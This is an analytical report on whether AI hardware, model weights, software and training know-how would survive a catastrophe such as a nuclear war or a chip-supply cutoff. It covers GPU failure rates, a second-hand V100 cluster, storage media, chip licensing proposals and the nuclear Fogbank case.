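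Meta's later failure rate was lower. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a job with about 32,000 GPUs. Assuming eight GPUs to a server, the same two causes come to about 3 percent a year. Memory had become the most common cause, partly because Meta had fixed other faults and quickly removed malfunctioning GPUs. Removing a suspect chip protects a training run, but a holder who couldn't replace it would want to move it to easier work.

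At the other extreme, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many faults needing vendor repair. If every fault were permanent, the losses would be 22 to 46 percent a year.

### An experiment with 128 second-hand GPUs

The closest thing to a test of running AI hardware after chip production stops is DumpsterCluster, which Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built entirely from used parts. It has 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs, a model released in 2018, in 16 servers with used processors, motherboards and network cards. The team bought the GPUs in 2024 for about $200 each and spent about $32,000 on the whole cluster. By March 2026 the same parts cost $22,000, while a new server with eight B200s cost $600,000.

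The builders stress-tested every GPU before installing it and rejected those that were unfit. They also provided 10 percent more GPUs than they needed. Then they ran language models on the cluster for a year.

A V100 has only 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for a large model, and its links to other GPUs are slow. The team therefore wrote software that splits a model by layers, the successive steps of its calculation. Each GPU holds one or a few layers, runs them and passes the result to the next GPU. The software can spread a version of Llama with 70 billion weights across up to 80 GPUs. The servers' ordinary processors handle the transfers, so the GPUs can keep computing while data moves.

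The table shows how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the cluster processed per second, compared with one new chip for the small model and eight new chips for the large one.

| Model and task | 128 V100s | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, long prompts | 224,000 | 29,000 (one chip) | 63,000 (one chip) |
| 8 billion weights, long answers | 8,100 | 11,500 (one chip) | 26,000 (one chip) |
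| 70 billion weights, long prompts | 1,500 | 20,000 (eight chips) | 37,000 (eight chips) |
| 70 billion weights, long answers | 2,500 | 10,400 (eight chips) | 24,700 (eight chips) |

Cao and colleagues call the cluster's speed on the 70-billion-parameter model competitive, which seems generous. In theory, 128 V100s can do twice as many 16-bit operations per second as eight H100s, but in these tests they processed between a quarter and a thirteenth as many tokens. Counting old chips in H100e can therefore make them look much more useful than they are.

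On an average grid, the cluster also emitted about 4 times as much carbon per token as current hardware for the small model and over 40 times as much for the large one. Nearly all of the cluster's emissions came from electricity, so its energy use per token must have been higher by roughly the same factors. Old chips would be most useful to someone with plenty of electricity and no better hardware.

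The hardware held up well. The team recorded 58 incidents in the year and fixed 50 of them with resets. The other eight needed new parts: five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. Cao and colleagues divide these eight failures by the 128 GPUs to get a failure rate of 6.25 percent a year, but the rate for GPUs alone was 0.8 percent. One failure is too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could be as high as about 4 percent. Screening had also already removed the weakest GPUs. Even so, the result is good evidence that accelerators can do useful work long after big companies discard them.

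This evidence applies only to inference. Cao and colleagues expect such a cluster to be poorly suited to training, because its slow links would hold training back and one failure can undo work across the whole machine.

### From a failure rate to a surviving share

The earlier formula for attrition, with the yearly rate written as *d*, gives:

working share after *t* years = (1 − *d*)^*t*

The table uses three rates. The 4 percent comes from the rough estimate for Titan, and the 9 percent comes from counting every GPU fault in the Llama 3 run as permanent. The 25 percent is an assumption for badly run sites, close to the rate in Titan's worst period and the lower end of IBM's range.

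| Attrition rate | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 88% | 82% | 66% | 17 years |
| 9% | 75% | 62% | 39% | 7 years |
| 25% | 42% | 24% | 6% | 2.4 years |

In the chip-supply case, with 31 million H100e running at the start, about 21 million would remain after ten years at an annual loss rate of 4 percent, 12 million at 9 percent and under 2 million at 25 percent. Well-run data centres would probably lose between 4 and 9 percent a year, barring a hidden defect like Titan's.

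Real failure rates aren't constant. New machines often have a burst of early failures, as Delta did during testing, and wear raises the rate again later. The oldest H100s are only about four years old, so ten-year figures for them are extrapolations.

Using one average rate for all sites also exaggerates the losses. Suppose half the chips are in good sites that lose 4 percent a year and half are in bad ones that lose 25 percent. Applying the average rate of 14.5 percent to all the chips would leave 21 percent of them after ten years. With the separate rates, 36 percent would remain, nearly all of them in the good sites. Over time, a growing share of the surviving hardware would belong to whoever maintained it best.

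Ageing would disrupt large training runs sooner than inference, because one failure can stop thousands of chips in a training run but usually stops only one server or a small group during inference. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. Recovery with ordinary methods takes 10 of those minutes, so the GPUs do useful work only 44 percent of the time. Their new method raises this to 80 percent by letting most of the machine continue during a repair. If age tripled the failure rate, failures would come every 6 minutes, and a job using ordinary methods would make almost no progress. Using a third as many chips would restore the 18-minute gap.

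### What would make chips fail faster

A shortage of cheap parts could do more damage than accelerator failures. Five of the eight parts that DumpsterCluster needed were ordinary processors, and one broken processor can idle a server's eight healthy GPUs. Network parts rarely fail, but a failed switch with no replacement cuts off every server that relies on it. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Alibaba loses 0.057 percent of its links between servers and switches each month, and that 0.051 percent of its switches have a critical error or crash. Each rate comes to less than 1 percent a year.

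Heat would be a problem wherever pumps, fans or filters wore out, as the difference between Titan's coolest and warmest positions shows. Power cuts would also strain the equipment, which cools during each cut and heats up again afterwards. Cui and colleagues note that such cycles can loosen a GPU's electrical contacts. This was rare on Delta, where GPUs dropped their connection 31 times in 855 days, but a server that ran on solar panels without batteries would go through a cycle every day.

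Some faults take expertise more than spare parts to fix. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, seven servers caused 37 interruptions through numerical errors, including wrong results that set off no alarm. Engineers took several hours to several days to find the source. A fault in the built-in software of some storage drives also stopped them from saving data. Without the manufacturer, whoever held the surviving hardware would have to write their own fix or do without those drives.

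### What would make them last longer

Accelerators should last longer under lighter use. The operators of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, keep their GPUs busy 85 to 94 percent of the time for five or six years, then move them to less intensive work. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) therefore assumes a ten-year life for Jean Zay's H100 servers, with six years of heavy use and four of lighter use. It assumes nine years for storage, 20 for cooling and 25 for the power equipment. These are planning figures based on the operators' practice with earlier machines, because they installed the H100s only in 2024.

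Operators can also give the most reliable chips to the most demanding jobs. At Titan, Zimmer and colleagues calculated that a job on 4,000 of the old GPUs would fail every 11 hours on average, and one on 4,000 replacements every 57 hours. They changed the scheduling so that large jobs got more of the reliable GPUs, and spent almost nothing on hardware.

Stripping broken machines for parts would probably help most. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each, and 9 percent of the working accelerators fail each year. After three years, 75 percent of the accelerators would still work, but only about 100 servers would have all eight. Technicians could raise that to about 750 by moving working accelerators out of damaged servers. The damaged servers would also supply processors, fans, power units and cables.

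Cannibalising works best with many identical machines, so a holder with 10,000 H100s would be better off than one with the same computing power spread across ten types of chip. Newer designs make cannibalising harder. In Nvidia's GB200 systems, two GPUs and a processor share a board, so a fault in one may put all three out of use unless somebody can repair the board.

Chips in storage could extend the supply further. Resistors in Titan's GPUs could fail even when the GPUs were idle, as long as current was flowing, which suggests that unplugging spare chips is safer than leaving them on standby. If unplugged chips hardly deteriorate in a dry, clean room, a holder with one spare for every running chip could replace each failure and keep full capacity for 1/*d* years, or 25 years at 4 percent annual attrition, 11 at 9 percent and 4 at 25 percent.

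This makes attrition less important in a nuclear war than the failure rates alone would suggest. In the illustrative case where chips in the United States and China stop running, there are nearly seven intact but idle H100e for every one in use. Even at 25 percent attrition a year, the idle chips could replace every failure for more than 25 years, provided that people could reach them, ship them across borders and keep them dry. In the chip-supply case, almost every chip would already be in use, so there would be few spares and each permanent failure would reduce the world's computing capacity.

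## Would model weights and the software to run them survive?

An accelerator is useless until someone loads a model onto it. Weights should be the easiest part of the stock to save, because any surviving copy can replace a lost one. Encryption keys and vendors' software are more likely to be lost.

### How large the files are

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of weights, which engineers also call parameters, times the number of bits that each one takes up. The model card for *Kimi K3*, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives 2.8 trillion parameters in a format called MXFP4. This format uses four bits per weight plus an eight-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, or 4.25 bits on average:

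2.8 × 10^12 × 4.25 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.49 × 10^12 bytes

That is about 1.5 terabytes. It fits on one portable drive, and a 100-megabit connection could transfer it in about 33 hours.

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the accelerators' own memory. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,490 gigabytes and an H100 has 80, so the model needs at least 19 H100s. In practice an operator would use 24, in three servers of eight, which would leave about 430 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. A single server with eight of the newer B300s has about 2.3 terabytes, enough for the whole model.

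Other strong open models are much smaller. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion parameters and compares it with rivals that have 428 to 975 billion. In October, the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The table gives sizes calculated from the parameter counts, at 4.25 bits per parameter and at the older standard of 16 bits. The chip counts cover the weights alone.

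| Model | Parameters | Size at 4.25 bits | 80 GB chips | Size at 16 bits | 80 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 0.20 TB | 3 | 0.75 TB | 10 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 0.29 TB | 4 | 1.1 TB | 14 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 0.53 TB | 7 | 2.0 TB | 25 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.5 TB | 19 | 5.6 TB | 70 |

Compressing a 16-bit model to four bits usually reduces its accuracy somewhat. Moonshot avoided much of this loss by using the four-bit format during the later stages of training.

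Even the 240,000 H100e in the most pessimistic nuclear-war case could run about 10,000 copies of Kimi K3 at once, if people could group the servers in threes. Very old chips are less suitable. The 128 second-hand V100s in DumpsterCluster have 2 terabytes of memory in total, but each of Kimi K3's 93 layers would fill an entire V100, so the software would have to split the model into pieces smaller than a layer.

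Someone with less hardware would have to use a weaker model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculates that limiting the choice to models that fit on one server lowers the best available score on a widely used index of AI ability by ten points, and limiting it to one GPU lowers it by 23. By comparison, the best open model was three points behind the best closed one. Small models improve quickly, though. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU matched frontier models released no more than a year earlier.

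### How much capability would survive in open weights

At the start of December 2026, the strongest open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a single index. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

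Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. In cyber security, the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026), and Epoch AI later estimated six to seven months.

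The measured lag of open models behind closed ones depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident.

K3.1 Pro's position varies widely between rankings. At its launch in October, it came second on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But it came 13th in a ranking drawn from more than 17,500 real working sessions (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). All these comparisons leave out models that companies use only internally, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with such models.

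If every closed model disappeared, the world would lose roughly three to ten months of public progress, and more compared with the labs' internal models. This is a modest loss next to several years without new chips. Survivors running the best open model would still have most of the AI capability the public had before the catastrophe.

### Who has the copies

Most open weights are on Hugging Face, an American hosting service where Moonshot, Mistral and many other developers publish their models. If it shut down permanently, people would have to find copies elsewhere. The Kimi K3 model card also links to ModelScope, a similar service that Alibaba runs in China.

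Companies that sell access to open models need their own copies of the weights. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many hosts, had open weights in August 2026, and that 79 percent of the developers it surveyed used open models. The popular ones are therefore probably stored in many data centres, though nobody seems to have established how many or in which countries.

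Download counts don't show how many copies of a model exist, because a server that fetches the model every time it starts can add hundreds of downloads without keeping any of them. Many hobbyists have room for a 20-gigabyte model, but few would keep a 1.5-terabyte model that they cannot run, so the most capable open models may have the fewest private copies.

Free hosting isn't guaranteed even in peacetime. The publisher of *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a compressed version of Kimi K3, asks for donations because storage on Hugging Face "is becoming the main bottleneck". Governments could also restrict hosting. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, writes that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could stop American hosts from offering the files but would not directly affect copies abroad.

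Even a fairly small number of scattered copies can make a model likely to survive. If each of 20 copies had only a 10 percent chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance of losing them all would be 12 percent. With 100 copies, it would be about 0.003 percent. Real copies do not survive or fail independently, because many are in the same few regions. A nuclear war that cut off both the United States and China could make Hugging Face and ModelScope unavailable at the same time, and survivors would have to rely on hosts, universities and companies in other countries. They would be more likely to find a copy of a model that had been public for a year than of one released the week before.

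Developers split large models into many files, and a surviving copy won't run properly if any of them is missing or damaged. Hugging Face provides a checksum for each large file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Anyone with a record of the checksum can use it to detect damage. If two copies have damage in different files, a technician can combine the intact files into one good copy.

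### How long storage lasts without power

The copies closest to the accelerators are mostly on solid-state drives, which are the worst medium to leave unplugged because they store data as electric charge, which leaks away slowly, or faster in heat. The table compares them with the alternatives. The figures for solid-state drives are minimums from JEDEC, the body that sets standards for memory chips, and apply to drives that have already reached their rated limit for written data. Drives with less wear should keep data considerably longer.

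| Medium | How long it keeps data unpowered | Where the figure comes from | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre solid-state drive | 3 months at 40 °C | JEDEC minimum for a worn drive | A compatible server |
| Consumer solid-state drive | 1 year at 30 °C | JEDEC minimum for a worn drive | Almost any computer |
| Hard disk | Perhaps a decade | Rough estimate, no common standard | A computer, and a motor that still turns |
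| LTO magnetic tape | Up to 30 years if cool and dry | Manufacturers' rating | A tape drive of the right generation |
| Archival film | 500 years or more | Manufacturer's ageing tests | A scanner and decoding software |
| Laser-written glass | 10,000 years | Microsoft's estimate from heating tests | A specialised microscope |

The longer figures are all extrapolations. LTO tape only went on sale in 2000, so no cartridge has yet reached thirty years.

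Tape is probably the best medium for storing weights over the decade or two in which surviving accelerators would matter. One LTO-9 cartridge holds 18 terabytes, enough for more than ten copies of Kimi K3. But no drive reads more than three generations of cartridge, so tapes stored without a compatible drive may be unreadable later.

Data stored on film or glass would outlast the chips by centuries, so it would be more useful to historians than to anyone restarting AI. In 2020 the code-hosting company GitHub stored 21 terabytes of public software on 186 reels of film in a former coal mine on Svalbard, an Arctic island group. At that density, Kimi K3's weights would take 14 reels. The archive predates today's models and most of the software that runs them.

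These lifetimes matter little if somebody copies the files to a fresh drive every year or two, which takes one computer and a few hours of electricity. Data is most at risk at a large site that loses power for many months while nobody can remove the drives.

### Closed weights

The companies behind the best closed models also need many working copies, because they serve customers from many data centres and partly through other companies' clouds. These copies are much harder to use after a catastrophe. Companies normally encrypt stored weights, which are useless without the key. The working copy in an accelerator's memory is lost when the power goes off. The software for running the model may exist only within the company, and the company's systems may not start until they have connected to a central login service.

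Security advice pushes companies further in this direction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) urges states to protect the weights of the most advanced systems from "rogue actors". A 2024 report on securing model weights from the research organisation RAND recommended keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. This makes sense against thieves and spies, who need only one badly guarded copy, but it also leaves fewer backups and fewer people who could recover the model.

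Companies could reduce this conflict by dividing the key. A standard cryptographic method splits a key into, say, seven parts, any three of which can rebuild it. If each keyholder had an even chance of surviving, at least three of the seven would survive 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a single keyholder. A thief would have to obtain three parts instead of one. The seven keyholders would need to live in different regions, and the survivors would need to be able to reach each other afterwards.

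In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included future research on old models, some users' attachment to them, and the models' possible welfare. The commitment protects weights from routine deletion when a model is retired, but offers less protection in a catastrophe that destroys the company, because the minimum period would end then.

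In the chip-supply case, the companies and their staff would still be there, so closed weights should survive about as well as open ones. The same is true of a pandemic, unless it killed or cut off the few people who controlled the keys. After a nuclear war, open weights would be much more likely to survive than closed ones.

### Drivers, libraries and data

To run a model, a computer needs the weights, a description of how they fit together, and several layers of software that turn the model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip.

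| Component | What it does | Can outsiders archive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model code and settings | Arrange the weights into a working model and convert text into numbers | Yes, if the developer published them with the weights |
| Inference program | Loads the model and shares the chips among users | Yes, the main ones are open source |
| Compiler and mathematical libraries | Translate the model's operations into chip instructions | Yes, but only Nvidia can change the closed parts of its own; most of AMD's are open |
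| Driver | Lets the operating system control the chip | Yes, with the same limits |
| Firmware | Controls the chip from within and starts it up | Much of it is already on the device, but only the vendor can approve new versions |
| Training data | Supplies the examples for further training | Partly |

The software takes up tens of gigabytes at most, a few percent of the space Kimi K3 needs. But it is easy to forget to save, because engineers are used to downloading it when they need it. The first command in one set of instructions on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page downloads an inference program called vLLM and the many other packages it needs. Without internet access, someone who had saved only the weights would be stuck at that step.

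The versions also have to match. A new model may need a recent vLLM, which needs recent libraries, which need a recent driver. The usual solution is a container, a single file that packages a program with everything it needs except the driver and firmware. A holder who stored a container, the matching driver and the weights together, and tested them offline, would need little else for inference. LLM Gateway's *Kimi K3 Open Weights Are Out* lists two alternatives to vLLM for running Kimi K3, SGLang and TokenSpeed.

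Software does not wear out, so versions that work together on the day of the catastrophe should keep working, but some changes would require the vendor. Nvidia's chips accept only firmware with Nvidia's digital signature, so nobody else could correct a fault in it. Google's TPUs would be harder for a new holder to use than the same number of Nvidia H100s, because most TPUs are in Google's own data centres and rely on a closed Google library.

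Training data is the biggest gap in what open developers publish. Nvidia lists the size and collection method of Kimi K3's training data as undisclosed. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the official definition of open-source AI. Some models outside that group are exceptions, such as one that a Swiss public consortium released with its data and training code.

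Survivors wouldn't need the original training data to run a model or to adapt it with their own examples. To train a new model, they could start from public datasets. FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web text that Hugging Face published in 2024, has about 15 trillion tokens and takes up 44 terabytes, which would fit on three LTO-9 tapes. They would also need to know how to select, mix and use such data, and part of that knowledge is unpublished.

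### Chips that need permission to run

Today's accelerators generally work for whoever has them. Several proposals to stop smuggling or unapproved training would change that, and could make the remaining chips much less useful to survivors.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes offline licensing, in which a cryptographic key, or licence, lets a chip do a fixed amount of work, such as a certain number of operations. The chip then shuts down or slows down until its operator gets another licence from the provider. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips with a firmware update, possibly within a year. The chips would need three features that Petrie calls relatively common: a check that firmware is genuine, a block on returning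 to older versions, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power.

The licences would still work without an internet connection, and they are small enough to send by radio or carry on a memory stick. The danger is that the provider, or the secret key it uses to sign them, might no longer exist.

Suppose each licence covers 90 days of work at full speed and chips renew at different times. If the provider vanished, the average chip would have 45 days of work left. Without the licensing system, it would have about 25 years left at an attrition rate of 4 percent a year, or 11 years at 9 percent. If chips shut down completely when their licences ran out, around 99 percent of the stock's remaining work would therefore be lost. Holders could make their licences last longer by using the chips less, since the limit counts operations, not days. A hospital that ran its server for two hours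 a day could make 45 days of work last for about a year and a half.

Location checks are less dangerous. In a typical design, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server disappeared, nobody could confirm where the chip was, but the chip would keep working unless its designers had made it shut down without the check.

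The US Chip Security Act would require some check of this general kind, but only for exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), in November negotiators were considering it for the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. The committee's version would give the government up to a year after enactment to require a way of verifying whether a chip had been diverted. Inspections, company attestations or location signals could each satisfy the requirement.

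The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

A law that requires only location verification would leave surviving chips usable. The risk would be much greater if a later law combined location verification with licensing and withheld licences from any chip whose location the provider could not confirm, because a network failure could then also stop chips from running. Legislators could limit the damage by requiring licence providers in several countries or by having long-lasting emergency licences prepared in advance. Either measure would give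 thieves and smugglers more targets, much as extra copies of closed weights do.

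## How much of the knowledge needed to build frontier models is published?

Survivors who had accelerators, weights and compatible software could run the old models. To train a new one, they would also need to know which design to use, how to choose the data, and what to do when a run goes wrong. Enough of this is public for a small team to build a good model, though it would probably be a year or two behind the best. The rest is in companies' internal files or known only to their employees.

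| Kind of knowledge | Example | Where it is now | Who would have it after a nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published designs and methods | DeepSeek's report on its V3 model | Papers and public code all over the world | Almost anyone with an archive |
| Complete open recipes | Olmo 3, Marin | Public code, with large datasets on a few hosts | Anyone who saved the code and data together |
| Company secrets | Data mixtures, results of failed experiments | Protected company systems and staff | Surviving staff, and anyone who could unlock the systems |
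| Tacit knowledge of very large runs | Noticing early that a run is going wrong | People who have done it | Places where those people survived |

In the chip-supply case, the people who have this knowledge now would keep all of it. A pandemic would mainly threaten company secrets and tacit knowledge, which depend on particular employees.

### What the papers contain

Most of the largest new models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion of them per token. DeepSeek published the design in December 2024, which lets Nvidia train the model to measure the speed of its newest systems. The technical report also gives the number of chips (2,048), the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens) and a method for training with 8-bit arithmetic.

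Published methods spread quickly. The optimiser Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights after each batch of text, first appeared on a researcher's blog in 2024. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 explained how to keep Muon stable during a training run on 15.5 trillion tokens. By 2026 the American open project Marin was using a version of Muon for its largest model (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*).

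Chinese labs disclose much less about their data. The DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 reports describe the sources of the training data only in general terms. A team working from these reports could copy the architecture closely but would have to assemble its own data by trial and error.

Published knowledge may also become less complete. In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht (2026) credits much of the field's past progress to shared code, data and benchmarks, and complains that large language models brought a sharp turn towards closed development. An archive of papers is therefore likely to be weakest on the newest methods.

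### Recipes that anyone can rerun

Developers can release a model's weights without releasing the data and code used to train it. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) calls models "open source" only if their training data and code are released too, and places Nvidia's Nemotron models between open-weight and open-source because Nvidia publishes much of their data but not all of it.

The American non-profit Ai2 released one of the most complete recipes, Olmo 3, in November 2025. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter article by one of the model's developers, lists the full training data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) as part of the release. The checkpoints would be especially useful to survivors, who could practise the late stages of a run without repeating the compute-intensive early ones. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts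 as the first fully open "thinking" model* puts the main dataset at six trillion tokens. It would fit on a single LTO-9 tape if it had the same number of bytes per token as FineWeb.

Olmo 3's largest version has only 32 billion weights. Ai2 has since gained more computing power. In May 2026 it began operating new machines from a project for which the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia had awarded it $152 million (Ai2's *Open by design*, 2026).

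Marin, a project of the non-profit Open Athena, has published a recipe for a much larger model, with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for each token. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the compute. With 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, the team finished the main training run of 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026, almost four weeks before the completion date given in Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

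A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active weight per token:

6 × 23 × 10^9 × 18 × 10^12 ≈ 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a fifteenth of the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Marin's chips are equivalent to roughly 1,900 H100e, so even in the most pessimistic nuclear-war case, the 240,000 H100e still running would be enough for over a hundred such clusters. Survivors would therefore have enough hardware to follow the recipe, but it wouldn't produce a frontier model.

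The team was also very small, having grown from one full-time employee to ten in about a year, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). Hall, who co-founded Marin, was away for the weeks before the launch and says the work barely suffered. This is limited evidence that such a project can continue without a key person, since the other people who knew the system were still there.

Saving such a recipe requires archiving the developers' discussions as well as their code. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer 2026) says that everything needed to reproduce Snowball, a smaller Marin model, is public on GitHub and Discord, a commercial chat service. Someone who archived only the code would lose the discussions of why the team made its choices.

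### How far open work is behind

Fully open projects have often needed about a year to match a good open-weight model of similar size. Marin's first model came out in May 2025, ten months after Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and equalled or beat it on 16 of 19 tests. Feuer estimates that in October 2026 Snowball was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size, and about as good as a model OpenAI released in August 2025. Olmo 3 did better in its class. Interconnects called it the best base model with 32 billion weights, but that was the judgement of Olmo 3's own developers.

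Open-weight models are three to ten months behind the best public closed models, and fully published recipes are behind open-weight models. Adding the two lags puts fully published recipes one to two years behind the best public closed models. This estimate is rough because the comparisons use different tests and model sizes.

Much of the remaining gap is in post-training, everything done to a model after its first long pass through the training text. It includes reinforcement learning, where a program rewards the model for correct results. Feuer says that open software for this is immature and that very little good data is public. Some newer companies have solved the problem by buying private datasets from brokers and hiring large teams to build their own software. Marin's team made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, and the one it released descends from a chain of 14 models,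 most of which got worse on at least one test. A team with different data would have to make its own choices about post-training, even if it had a written recipe recording the Marin team's.

Leading labs keep other things secret too, such as their data mixtures and the results of failed experiments. A surviving employee who remembered that an idea didn't work could save a new team weeks of chip time. The most valuable secrets would be more efficient algorithms, because survivors could not buy more chips. Many of the people who know these secrets work in a few cities, including San Francisco, London, Beijing and Hangzhou. A war that hit those cities could destroy a larger share of this knowledge than of the world's hardware.

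People can rediscover a secret method faster when they know that the result is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, without publishing the method behind it. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described how it had trained the model. Survivors would have a similar advantage, since they could see what the old closed models had achieved.

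But these lags were measured while the leading labs were still operating. Open developers could train on the outputs of stronger models, hire people from other companies and buy more compute. The same teams would probably progress more slowly after a catastrophe.

### Could the knowledge be lost even if the documents survive?

The best-known argument that documents aren't enough is about nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in a limited sense, because later generations would have to reinvent them to some extent even if they had the old diagrams.

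MacKenzie and Spinardi give the evidence in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory had room for about 40 people, because some physicists thought making a bomb would be easy once they had the plutonium or uranium. Within three years, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Decades later, American weapon designers told interviewers that a new colleague needed five years to become useful. One had tried to write a textbook on weapon design and given up.

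The Soviet atomic bomb project was close to a direct test of the argument. Its physicists set out to copy the first American plutonium bomb, using a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs. They still needed four years, slightly longer than the American project, and their leader said they had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it needed and relevant computer programs, but by 1991, after about fifteen years of work, it had not built a bomb. A lack of skilled people was one of its main problems.

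MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify the argument in several ways. Later teams know that a bomb is possible, and some of the skills survive in related industries such as nuclear power. A crude bomb might need less craft than the weapons that governments have built. Most programmes also had to produce their own plutonium or uranium, so the time they took is weak evidence of how hard the design was.

An American experiment in the 1960s gives some support to those doubts. Nautilus describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified information. They produced a credible design but never had to build it, and much of the difficulty in the Soviet and Iraqi programmes came from turning a design into a working object.

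### Fogbank

The United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in its nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee had made it in the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, decided that it needed more.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, says that the NNSA had kept few records of the process, that almost all the expert staff had left, and that only a small pilot plant remained. The new factory opened about a year late, and the NNSA found problems with its product in March 2007. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million, including $23 million to develop a substitute material.

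One cause was the warhead's need for an impurity in the original material, which the original workers may never have known about. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises an account from a Los Alamos journal, in which engineers rebuilt the process from old records, made a purer material than before, and then had to change the process to put the impurity back.

How much knowledge the NNSA lost is disputed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces the agency's denial that it forgot the recipe, along with its admission that retirements made the work harder. The Center itself blames bad management. GAO's account supports both explanations, since the NNSA had lost its experts but also left the pilot plant underused and started the new factory late. The loss was temporary, as the agency was producing usable Fogbank by 2008.

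### Does the argument apply to AI?

The Fogbank problem applies less strongly to AI, mainly because AI code carries out much of the work it describes. Making Fogbank requires turning written records into a physical process, and a detail nobody wrote down can get lost. Running Marin's code on the same data and the same kind of machine repeats what the team did, including steps nobody thought to explain. If one of those steps mattered without anyone realizing it, as the impurity in Fogbank did, it would survive in an exact copy. It could disappear if survivors had to rebuild a dataset from a description and cleaned it differently.

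AI developers can also practice much more easily than nuclear weapons designers. Nuclear tests are rare and destroy most of the instruments near them, whereas an AI team can train a small model in hours and inspect every number. Results on small models also help predict how large ones will perform. Marin's two previous large runs each finished within 1 percent of the predicted loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text.

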